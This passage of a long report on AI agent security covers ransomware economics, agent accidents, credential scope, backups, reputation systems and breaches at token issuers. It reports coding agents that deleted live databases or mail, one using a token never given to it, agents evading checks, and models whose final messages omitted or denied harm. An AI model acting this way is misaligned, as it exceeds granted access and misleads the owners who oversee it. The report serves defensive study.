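| Sabotage | No money | The cost of rebuilding, and the work lost meanwhile |
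| Use as a route to other systems | Whatever the next system holds | The clean-up, plus claims from customers or suppliers who were harmed |
| Accident | Nothing, because there is no attacker | The same as for sabotage |

### Data that only its owner would buy

Kindervag expected criminals to lose interest in data that nobody would buy. An extortionist doesn't need an outside buyer, because the owner is the customer. A ransomware gang can therefore profit from files that might fetch nothing on a criminal market. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, give the criminals' profit, when every victim gets the same demand, as

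(ransom − cost of handling the payment) × number of victims who pay − fixed cost

How many victims pay a ransom depends mainly on what the files are worth to them and whether they trust the criminals to return them. The files' resale price isn't part of the profit calculation. Suppose 40% of 1,000 victims would pay $300, and each payment costs $10 to handle. The criminals make $116,000 before fixed costs. If they raise the ransom to $350, they make $119,000 if 35% of victims still pay, but only $102,000 if 30% do. Criminals can therefore find the most profitable ransom by trial and error. In the simplest version of the model, most victims refuse to pay that amount.

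Attackers can earn more by charging each victim a different price. In 2017, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues suggested that criminals might guess what a victim would pay from the number of files and the age of the computer. A language model that reads the victim's whole mailbox could probably make a much better estimate. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes an earlier model in which attackers who don't know how much a victim values its data expect to earn less and demand lower ransoms. If the assistant's mailbox contains the company's accounts and insurance policy, an attacker has a good basis for setting the price.

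Extortionists can also copy files and threaten to publish them. ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Trends in 2026 Shift Toward Data Extortion Without File Encryption* (2026) reports that criminals are turning to this method partly because more organisations can restore locked files from backups. Coveware (2026), a company that handles extortion cases, reports an average ransom of $1,880,612 for the second quarter of 2026 but a median of $150,000. Much of the gap comes from a few very large payments, including some by law firms whose confidential records a group had threatened to expose. Such records may have no obvious resale market, but a law firm will pay a great deal to keep them private.

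Most victims of such threats refuse to pay. According to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*, only 19% of Coveware's cases involving data theft alone ended in payment in the third quarter of 2025. Even that rate could make an ordinary mailbox worth stealing. Suppose a mailbox would sell for $2, but one owner in five would pay $500 to keep it private. The mailbox is then worth an average of $100 to the thief, before the cost of labour. In the earlier example of 10,000 assistants, the attack was profitable if each mailbox was worth more than $20, even if the card had no money on it.

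If the owner refuses to pay a ransom, the attacker gains nothing, but the owner still has to recover. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of recovery at $1,700,200, not counting any ransom. In the same survey, 48% of victims whose data was encrypted had paid the ransom, so about half had to repair their systems even though the attackers got no ransom from them.

### Attackers who don't want money

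Suppose the owner is bidding for a contract and the assistant's mailbox contains the draft bid. A rival who reads it can offer a slightly lower price and win. Nobody else would pay for that email, and after the deadline even the rival has no use for it, so its market price is close to zero. A government that spies on the owner may not expect any income. A former employee who wants revenge gains no money from deleting the supplier records, however long the owner takes to replace them.

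A low spending cap deters none of them, and it doesn't deter an attacker who needs the assistant only as a way into the accounting system. Attacks can also happen without a profit motive. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a later statement by OpenAI. No human had chosen the target, and nobody was trying to make money from the break-in.

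Lowering value can still work here if it reduces what the owner stands to lose. Keeping the draft bid out of the assistant's mailbox protects it from the rival, however much the rival would have paid for it. A backup also protects the supplier records from the former employee, who can delete only the copy within reach.

### Accidents

An agent can destroy data without anyone attacking it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied 199 incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, all reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an agent's own action had caused harm or served an attacker. In 72 of them, the harm happened outside a demonstration or test. No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72, and only two were prompt injections. The most common harm was lost data, with 32 cases. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on agent products were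 prompt injections.

Public reports probably overstate the share of accidents, since an owner notices a missing database at once and may never notice a stolen copy. But accidents are clearly common enough to belong in the calculation. An accident isn't a compromise, so the formula for expected loss needs a second part:

expected loss = *P* × *L* + *A* × *M*

Here *A* is the probability of an accident and *M* is its cost. Suppose the purchasing assistant has a 2% chance of a compromise costing $10,000, as before, and a 5% chance of mistakenly deleting the mailbox, costing $4,000. The expected loss is $400 a year, half of it from accidents. An injection filter that halves *P* saves $100 but doesn't prevent accidents, because they involve no injected text. A backup that lowers the cost of a deleted mailbox to $400 saves $180, and it also reduces the loss if an attacker deletes the mailbox.

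### What the agents were able to delete

One of the best-documented accidents happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, says that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when a credential failed. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and used a token it found in an unrelated file to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The request deleted the live database within nine seconds. The next morning, customers came to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

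Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full access to the Railway account. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by action, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway says that tokens for a single project or environment existed, but that the option wasn't obvious when creating a token. Even if Railway is right, these tokens limited where an agent could act more than what it could do there, so a token created to manage the live site's domains would apparently still have allowed the agent to delete the live site's database.

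The agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this list a confession, but it isn't good evidence of why the agent acted. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of the 136 sessions where it had done harm.

Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev had lost the database of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses, with two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes using the coding agent Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure. The agent advised keeping the two sites separate, but Grigorev wanted to save $5 to $10 a month. Terraform keeps a file listing everything it manages. Grigorev had left that file on an old computer, so the agent created duplicates of existing infrastructure.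 While cleaning them up, it loaded the old file and used Terraform to destroy everything listed there, including the live course platform.

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. In early 2026, an OpenClaw assistant deleted more than 200 emails belonging to the safety director of Meta's superintelligence group. She had told it to wait for approval, but according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), she believes it lost that instruction when it summarised a long conversation to save space.

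| Case | What the agent's access allowed | A limit that would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Changing the live database during development work | A separate database for development |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Destroying anything listed in the file | A separate cloud account for the new site |
| OpenClaw, early 2026 | Deleting mail | Permission to suggest deletions but not to make them |
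| PocketOS, April 2026 | Everything in the hosting account | A token that expired after the domain work or couldn't delete storage |

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident offline, with software tests that reset a table in the live database, and asked current models to fix a bug. The models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. In 15 further sessions, the tests used a temporary database instead, and no live records were lost.

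Agents can have dangerous access for months without causing any loss. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose agents twice deleted tables from live systems. It reports that the tables were temporary and a developer had planned to rebuild them, so nothing of value was lost. The agents had the same permissions for the important tables.

### Scope and backups

Narrow permissions protect against accidents for the same reason they protect against attackers. Wang and colleagues gave about half of their rebuilt incidents defences taken from the original reports or the vendors' repairs. With checks outside the model, such as lists of permitted actions, scoped credentials and spending caps, five models caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions (about 4%). Without defences, they had caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions across all the incidents. When the researchers changed the details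 of a harmful action so that the check would miss it, the models caused harm in 98 of 352 sessions (about 28%).

An agent that keeps trying to finish a job can get past a check much as an attacker would, even if nobody intended it to. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task, so limiting what its own credentials allowed wouldn't have been enough. The owner also has to keep other credentials where the agent can't read them.

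A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it too. Railway kept PocketOS's ordinary backups with the data they copied, and the deletion removed both, leaving Crane with a copy three months old. Railway later recovered all the data from a separate copy it keeps for disasters. Grigorev's automatic backups also disappeared with the database, and AWS took 24 hours to restore it from a backup that Grigorev couldn't see. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a luckier case from November 2026. Claude deleted a University of Chicago law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes during a page-numbering job, but the storage service Dropbox had kept old versions that Claude couldn't reach.

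*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the owner must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Crane and Grigorev did not meet the second condition, because both needed their hosting companies' help. A leaked customer list fails the third however many copies the owner has, so backups protect well against an attacker who locks files but are useless against one who threatens to publish them.

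Restoring an old copy can also destroy newer work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file after a colleague had edited it erased the colleague's changes. Merging the versions preserved edits to separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

Backups also conflict with data minimization, because old mail that the owner deleted to protect it from theft can still be stolen from a backup. The owner can reduce the conflict by keeping the backup in an account that the assistant can't read, and by deleting old backups on a schedule. An attacker who hijacks the assistant then finds little mail, and the owner can still recover from a deletion. Someone who breaks into the backup account gets all the mail stored there, so that account needs strong protection.

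### Delay and undo

At the time of the PocketOS accident, Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a storage deletion made on its website, but deletions made through its API were immediate. Railway (2026) has since extended the delay to API deletions. The delay helps only if the owner notices the deletion in time, but most seem to. In the reports of mishandled files collected by *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 83% of the users whose reaction was known noticed the harm immediately. Even so, 40% of the cases with a known outcome ended in some permanent loss, often because no complete backup existed.

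Delaying deletion can inconvenience the owner. In a forum post, *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer complains that a deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit, so they couldn't install its replacement for 48 hours. They were told that customers couldn't shorten the wait. But if customers could shorten it with an ordinary token, an agent that found the token could do the same.

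*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also tested a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked intentional to the agent, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual, about 99% of the time, and interrupted the user less. Setting changes aside seems better than asking permission for every command, at least for files.

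Some actions can't be undone. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system for coordinating several agents in which each tool saves whatever it will need to reverse a change before making it. The system holds back irreversible actions, such as external email and payments, until the other agents' work can no longer affect them. The purchasing assistant's owner could use a similar delay by holding emails to new addresses for an hour and payments to new sellers until the next morning. Someone has to check what is waiting, or the delay only postpones the loss. The delay also doesn't prevent spying, because an attacker who has read the draft bid already has the information they wanted.

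### Why resale value is the wrong measure

Hardly anyone would buy two and a half years of other people's homework or three months of bookings at small car rental firms, so an owner who set limits by resale value would have left both databases almost unprotected. That owner would have worried most about the payment card, even though a bank may refund fraudulent purchases on it.

Resale value helps predict how many thieves will try, so it affects *P*. But it shouldn't determine how much an agent may delete, reveal or change, because those limits are meant to reduce *L* and *M*, which depend on the harm to the owner. The owner can estimate that harm by considering what would happen if someone deleted, published or secretly altered each item.

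The answers lead to different limits. If the supplier list is tedious to rebuild but contains no secrets, it needs a backup. The draft bid is easy to replace, but revealing it would do serious damage, so it should stay out of the assistant's mailbox. The suppliers' bank details appear on every invoice and are worth little to a buyer, but if someone changes one digit, the next payment may go to a stranger. The assistant should be able to read those details but not edit them.

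## Why can't identity and reputation be made worthless to steal?

Keeping the draft bid out of the assistant's mailbox protects the bid. The owner can't keep a good name out of the assistant's reach in the same way, because the assistant writes to suppliers under that name whenever it orders something. An attacker who takes over the assistant can write under it too, and the name is useful to both of them for the same reason:

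1. The stationer sends 20 boxes of paper on the strength of an email and waits 30 days for the money, because the owner has always paid.
2. The stationer can take that risk because an owner who didn't pay would lose the credit, the supplier, and perhaps other suppliers who heard about it.
3. The stationer can't see who wrote the email, so anyone who controls the assistant gets the same terms.
4. The name would become worthless to a thief if the stationer stopped acting on it. The owner would then have to pay in advance, like a stranger.

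This shows that a useful name must be worth something to a thief, but not that the thief must get all of its value. The stationer might limit credit to $500 of paper, delivered to the owner's office. Such conditions restrict a thief much more than the owner, and the partial remedies all depend on finding them.

### Reputation as something to lose

The second step is an old idea in economics. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps sellers honest when no court will enforce their promises. They assumed that sellers care only about money, and that customers tell each other at once about any cheating. Let π be the yearly profit that a seller earns by staying in business, *r* the interest rate, and *G* the one-time gain from cheating. Roughly, the seller stays honest if

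π / *r* > *G*

The left side is what all future profit is worth today. At an interest rate of 5%, a stationer that earns $2,000 a year has $40,000 to lose, so it won't cheat to gain less than that. A stationer that only just covers its costs has no future profit to lose, so in the model it always cheats, however fast news of the cheating spreads. Customers who want good quality therefore have to pay somewhat more than it costs to produce, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money". They call a firm's spending on its brand, such as an expensive sign, a "hostage", because the firm loses that money if its customers leave.

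They explain in a footnote why none of this restrains a thief. If everyone knows which sale will be the last, no premium is high enough to keep the seller honest, because the seller has no later sales to lose. Someone who has hijacked an assistant is in that position from the first message, because they expect to lose the name as soon as the owner notices, and the future business belonged to the owner anyway.

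Courts and contracts also keep people honest, and some deals need very little trust. If the owner pays for the paper in advance, the stationer doesn't have to care who the buyer is, so the owner's name is worth less to a thief at that shop. But then the owner has to rely on the stationer's reputation for delivering.

### Names that are free to replace

Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating couldn't come back under a new name, but online it often can. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this case in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, using a game in which strangers meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players.

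When names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because players can punish a cheat in the next round. When new names are free, a cheat can return looking exactly like a newcomer. The players' best response is to make newcomers "pay their dues": established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it until they have a record of their own. The average gain per round is then

1 − α / (2 − α)

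compared with 1 under permanent names. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average is about 0.95, so cheap names cost the group about 5% of what it could have had. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes.

This rules out letting owners discard a stolen name and take a new one for free, which might seem the simplest way to lower a name's value. Cheats would also change names, so suppliers would stop trusting new ones, and an owner who changed names often would always get a newcomer's terms.

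Friedman and Resnick propose limiting each person to one name per community, issued by an intermediary and encrypted so that even the intermediary couldn't tell whose name was whose. In their model, this restores full cooperation without exposing anyone's real identity. It would also make theft worse, because the victim couldn't get a second name unless the intermediary made an exception, and cheats would ask for the same exception.

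### When a better reputation is more tempting

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, combined the two theories in a model of AI agents that sell services. A better reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose by cheating and also more to run off with. Let *f* be the agent's fee as a share of the money it handles, θ the share it could steal, and β the weight it puts on next period's income compared with this period's. In the simplest case, with no deposit and a reputation that changes slowly, a better reputation makes cheating less tempting only if

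*f* / (1 − β) > θ

Their numerical examples use a fee of 6% and a stealable share of 70%. With β at 0.95, the fees earned by staying honest from now on are worth 1.2 times the current business, so a growing reputation strengthens the incentive to stay honest. With β at 0.90, those fees are worth only 0.6 times the current business, so every improvement in reputation makes cheating more attractive.

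The model describes the choice facing the agent's legitimate operator. A hijacker won't receive the future fees, so the left side shrinks to whatever the hijacker can collect before discovery, and a better reputation only increases the amount the hijacker can take.

### What expiry, scope and caps can do

"Identity" covers several things that a thief can use in different ways, and the tools from earlier sections work much better on some than on others.

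| What the thief gets | Expiry | Scope | Caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that nobody can reissue, such as fingerprints or a medical history | No use, because they stay true for life | Can keep the agent from reading them | Can limit how many records the agent reads, but one may be enough |
| An account that speaks for a person | Ends the thief's access, but not the effect of messages already sent | Can limit who receives messages, but hardly what they say | Can limit the number of messages, but one may be enough |
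| A signing key that others trust | Works if everyone who checks signatures refuses old keys | Can limit what a signature is good for | Can limit the number of signatures if the key sits in a device that counts them |
| Ratings earned by an agent | Old ratings can count for less, which also hurts honest agents | Can limit a rating to one kind of task | Can limit how much business a rating supports |

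In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's staff records, announced that intruders had copied the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people. The agency could issue new passwords, but it couldn't change facts about people, such as their fingerprints. Services can still lower the value of a copied fingerprint by not accepting it as sufficient proof of identity, just as they could stop treating a Social Security number as a secret. That doesn't work for a medical history, because the harm comes from other people knowing it. The owner can only withhold it from the agent, which is called data minimization, and guard any copy that has to exist.

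On 23 April 2013, hijackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes, after the news agency and the White House denied the story. Neither a limit of one post a day nor a credential that expired an hour later would have stopped the false report. Narrower permissions wouldn't have helped either, because the account existed to publish news. Someone who hijacked the purchasing assistant's email account could do similar harm with a single message telling the owner's customers to pay their invoices into a new bank account.

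**Signing keys.** A signing key lets its holder produce statements that other people's software accepts automatically. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and read email at about 25 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it by then. It was also meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's email service let it work for organisations' accounts too. Enforcing either the key's expiry or its scope would have stopped the attack. Ordinary tools like these probably help more with signing keys than with the other three assets. But during its proper lifetime and within its proper scope, a stolen key works as well for a thief as for its owner, and an issuer's key is worth as much as all the tokens the thief can forge with it.

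### Ratings for less than a cent

Ratings are the newest of these assets, and the best evidence about them comes from ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents. The registries are kept on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. One registry lists the agents and another holds ratings of them, so an agent can look up a stranger before paying it. The first registries opened on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that agents had more than 550,000 identities in blockchain-based markets by October.

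*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid description that named at least one service.

Faking a rating is easy. An agent's owner can't rate it directly, but anyone else can, without having bought anything, and the owner can open a second wallet and use that. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task. The registry's own summary is a plain average. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, and the highest possible rating is 100, the number of top ratings needed to lift the average to a threshold τ is

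*k* = *n* (τ − *m*) / (100 − τ), rounded up

Suppose buyers trust agents that score 90 or more. An agent averaging 88 needs one fake rating to qualify if it has four ratings, and ten if it has 50. The average rated agent had between two and seven ratings, so the median agent on each of the three blockchains needed only one fake rating.

The attack therefore costs the network fee for recording one rating, which had a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. To estimate what was at stake, Xiong and colleagues added up the payments that agents on Base had received. The median was $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of the attack there, and the mean was $16.74.

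An attacker can also destroy an agent's average rating without stealing anything. The registry doesn't limit ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The most-rated agent has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. A rival could do this to an honest competitor's agent for less than a cent, and its owner would lose the benefit of years of good work.

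The figure of 259 compares the fee with an agent's past earnings, not with what an attacker could steal by faking its rating. It also covers only agents to whom the researchers could trace at least one payment. They left out wallets shared by several agents and payments made through an escrow service, so any one agent may have earned more than they counted. Better tracing could still raise or lower the median, because it would also add agents to the calculation.

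The $0.0027 also buys only the rating, which works only if somebody relies on it. The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings, and buyers are supposed to choose whose opinions they count. A buyer who did that wouldn't be misled by a rating from an unknown wallet. Xiong and colleagues reply that the services meant to vet reviewers don't exist yet, but they don't show that anyone lost money because of a fake rating.

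They found signs of large-scale manipulation. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, because their wallets had received their first money from the same source as other reviewers' wallets. On Base, 87% of the rated agents had only flagged ratings. A shared source of money doesn't prove fraud, since a platform that sets up wallets for its users would leave the same trace. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged ratings typically lowered the scores of agents that also had unflagged ones, by a median of nine points.

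In one sense, reputations in ERC-8004 are already worthless to steal, because nobody needs to hijack a well-rated agent to get a good rating when a new one costs a fraction of a cent. But an honest agent gains just as little from its rating, because a careful buyer will ignore it.

### What happens when ratings are harder to fake

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, requiring proof of payment, and limiting how much any one reviewer counts. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They also recommend making influence more expensive as the stakes rise. Sun and colleagues describe one such system, Kleros, which picks jurors for disputes in proportion to the money they have deposited. Someone who splits the same sum among a hundred names gets no more influence than if they had deposited it all under one.

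*Anduin* (2026) tests ratings built from records of who paid whom. In a market where 813 buyers had spent a total of $41,331, pushing a chosen seller to the top of every buyer's list cost an attacker about 20% of that total, or more than $8,000. Under a weaker design, the attacker could do the same for a single 1.7-cent fee by sending money in a circle among its own accounts.

That is a large improvement for buyers, but it makes theft more attractive. If faking the top position costs $8,000, an attacker who wants it would do better to hijack the seller who already has it, provided hijacking costs less. Ratings that are harder to fake therefore need better guarding against theft.

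AgentValve avoids some of this by limiting what a reputation can be used for. Each agent sets a limit on how much money it trusts particular other agents with. A payment goes through only if a chain of agents from the buyer to the seller has enough unused trust, and it ties up that trust until the buyer reports on the result. Good feedback frees the trust for the next payment, and bad feedback removes it permanently. Suppose two customers each trust a seller with $10. An attacker who hijacks the seller can invent 10,000 more agents that all vouch for one another, but the customers still can't lose more than $20, because all the money has to pass through their two links to the seller.

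This spending cap on trust lowers the value of a stolen reputation, but it also limits the honest seller to $20 of unconfirmed business at a time. New sellers must also pay a fee to get their first link, much like Friedman and Resnick's dues. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, Zhang and colleagues found that losses stayed within the limit, and approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents. The limit covers only money paid through the system, so it wouldn't help with a false news report.

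### Partial remedies

The purchasing assistant's owner can't redesign a ratings market, but the owner or the services they use can take several simpler measures.

| Remedy | What happens to the value |
|---|---|
| A separate identity for the agent | Mostly moves. The owner's name stays out of reach, while the agent's name gains value as people learn to trust it |
| Messages marked as sent by an agent | Falls, as far as recipients trust marked messages less |
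| A deposit forfeited on misconduct | Stays the same for a thief. Part of the loss moves to whoever paid the deposit |
| Ratings tied to one kind of task | Falls for a thief who wants to do something else |
| A delay before publication | Stays much the same. The delay guards the account by giving someone time to notice |

**A separate identity** is probably the best place to start. The owner gives the assistant its own address, such as "orders" at the company's domain, and suppliers send their quotes there. A thief who takes over the assistant can't write to the owner's friends as the owner, or read password resets for the owner's other accounts, because those go to a mailbox the assistant can't open.

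The new address starts with no record, so the stationer may want payment in advance for a while. The owner can shorten that period by vouching for the address, ideally within limits, such as "Please accept orders for office supplies up to $200 from this address." An open-ended promise would put the owner's own name back at risk, because the stationer would blame the owner for anything the assistant did. After two years of prompt payment, the address will have a good reputation and be worth hijacking. The owner can then replace it and start again as a newcomer, which is unpleasant but much better than having to replace the company's name.

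**Marking messages** as sent by an assistant works if recipients treat marked messages differently. A supplier could accept an order from a marked message but phone the owner before changing the delivery address. A hijacked assistant would then be of little use for the most damaging requests, while ordinary orders would still go through. The mail service has to add the mark, because an attacker who controls the assistant would leave it off. The assistant must also be unable to send unmarked mail from the owner's account. If recipients get used to the mark and ignore it, a hijacked assistant becomes useful for damaging requests again.

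Proposals for agent markets often include deposits. *The Agent Economy* (2026) would require agents to put up money to cover possible damage, with larger deposits for those with poor reputations. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests bonds that an agent forfeits when it breaks a contract, but leaves the details to future work.

A deposit deters an owner who is tempted to cheat, but it hardly deters a thief who hijacks the agent. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of other people's money and could steal $700 of it, and its owner has put down a $500 deposit. An owner who cheats forfeits the deposit, gaining only $200 and ruining their reputation. A hijacker keeps the whole $700, because the deposit belonged to the owner. The deposit does give the owner more reason to guard the agent, since a hijacking would lose them another $500. It can also compensate the people whose money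 was stolen.

Somebody also has to decide when an owner's misconduct forfeits the deposit, and Friedman and Resnick point out that bonds need a central authority for this. They also argue that honest mistakes have to be punished, since other players would otherwise cheat and claim to have made a mistake. Hijackings raise the same problem, because if hijacked owners get their deposits back, every cheat has a reason to report a hijacking.

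Large deposits cost honest agents too, because the money can't earn anything elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues found that, under their assumptions, a larger deposit never creates new situations in which cheating pays. They leave open what happens when tying up the money costs more than the agent earns in fees, but suggest that such a deposit could defeat its own purpose.

The deposit helps the purchasing assistant's owner more if someone else pays it. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, the company that provides an agent makes specific promises about the agent's behaviour and backs them with money held on a public ledger. If the assistant breaks a promise, that company, which is best placed to prevent the owner's loss, could bear part of it. The promises must be checkable, like "never email an address that isn't on the list" rather than "never embarrass the owner",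 so this insurance suits lost money better than a lost reputation.

**Ratings for one kind of task** limit what a thief can do with a stolen reputation, much as scope limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential. A good record of delivering paper shouldn't persuade anyone to hand over $5,000 for a trade fair booking, so a thief who hijacks a well-rated stationer could cheat only people who want paper. But the stationer would have to start without ratings in every new line of business. ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach a label to each rating, which could support this, but nobody has standardized what the labels mean. Under the label "review", some people on Ethereum rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100, so a perfect 5 from one reviewer looked like a terrible score on another's scale.

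**A delay**, like the hold on emails and payments described earlier, works for the assistant's orders because few offices need paper within the hour. It works much less well for some other accounts. Holding every post for an hour would probably have stopped the false report from the White House, but a news agency that is always an hour late would soon lose the readers who make its account worth hijacking.

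## What still has to be guarded, and how should effort be divided?

Most measures that lower the value of what an agent holds depend on a service outside the agent. One service issues tokens that expire, another stores the real keys, and another refuses payments above a cap. An owner who replaces a hijacked email address relies on the company that hosts the mail. These services can act for all their customers, so a thief who would find little in any one agent has good reason to attack them instead.

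### Thefts from issuers

CyberScoop describes Drift, a Salesloft product, as an AI chat agent for sales. Drift held its customers' OAuth tokens for Salesforce, a service where companies keep records about their customers. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The intruder then searched the copies for passwords and keys to other services. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens, including its refresh tokens.

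Narrow scope did help protect email. The intruder also had tokens for Drift's email feature and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. They worked only for accounts that someone had connected to Drift, so the intruder couldn't reach the rest of each company's mail.

In June 2026, an intruder stole customers' tokens from Klue, which sells information about business competitors. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, the intruder used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that connects Klue to customers' other accounts, and the code collected their access and refresh tokens. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity the next day. Klue disabled the affected systems that morning, but the intruder already had the tokens. Klue has since banned GitHub tokens of that kind and switched to credentials that expire automatically, which shows that issuers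 can also lower the value of their own credentials.

Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, reports that the thieves copied business contacts, price quotes and sales notes from Huntress, a security company that used Klue, but no passwords or payment card data. Huntress could control what the token opened, but not how well Klue guarded it. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, reports that the thieves call themselves Icarus and sent extortion emails to the victims. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) blames a different group, and lists the breaches involving Drift, Klue and a third company, Gainsight, as examples of the same method.

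Attackers have also reached services that store secrets for developers:

- Hugging Face disclosed on 31 May 2024, according to BTW Media, that someone had got into Spaces, its service for running demonstration apps, and may have read secrets stored there. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* covers the same breach.
- In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, disclosed a break-in that had started at another company. Trend Micro traces it to malware at Context.ai, whose Google Workspace tokens gave the attackers a way into Vercel and its customers' settings.
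- In October 2026, an intruder reached an old system at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) says the intruder may have taken keys that users had saved in its hosted service, Console.
- Later that month, the hosting company Northflank told customers to assume that an intruder had decrypted all their stored settings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). Some customers reported that strangers were using their AI keys.

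| Service | Customers exposed | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Spaces, May 2024 | Unconfirmed | ITPro |
| Drift, August 2025 | More than 700 organisations potentially affected | CyberScoop |
| Vercel, April 2026 | Undisclosed, reportedly a limited subset of customer projects | Trend Micro |
| Klue, June 2026 | More than a dozen organisations confirmed | FINRA |
| OpenCode Console, October 2026 | 1.4% of Console users, with no total given | The Hacker News |
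| Northflank, October 2026 | Undisclosed | Bot Mutiny |

These counts are too incomplete to show which kind of issuer is most dangerous, but they do show that a single break-in can reach hundreds of organisations and that customers often can't find out how many others it affected.

Console worked like the vault described earlier: it let a team use a model without seeing the key. The team could also set a budget, but like any counter kept outside the provider, it couldn't limit what a thief with the key spent. Individual users reported losing from about €200 to $1,700, though OpenCode hasn't confirmed that anyone used a stolen key.

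The programs that pass requests to models need guarding for the same reason. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how attackers used a leaked master key for LiteLLM, a gateway to many companies' models, to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious software package that stole more credentials. Nobody had cancelled the key after it leaked. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been collecting AI keys and using AI tools to speed up their attacks.

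Some services store secrets unintentionally. A researcher found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, stored private messages between agents without access controls, according to CX Today's *Security Flaw in AI Agent Social Network Moltbook Exposes Risks*. Some contained keys to other services.

The purchasing assistant's owner can't defend any of these companies, but can reduce the value of what they hold. The owner can do this by disconnecting services the assistant no longer uses, giving each tool its own key, and setting spending limits at the provider. The owner should also know where to cancel each key, because deleting a key from Console, for example, doesn't cancel it.

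### The case for guarding access

Someone who cares mainly about preventing compromises can point out that no limit undoes some losses. Once a rival has read the draft bid, the owner can't make them forget it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, makes this argument mathematically. They calculate expected harm as

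probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

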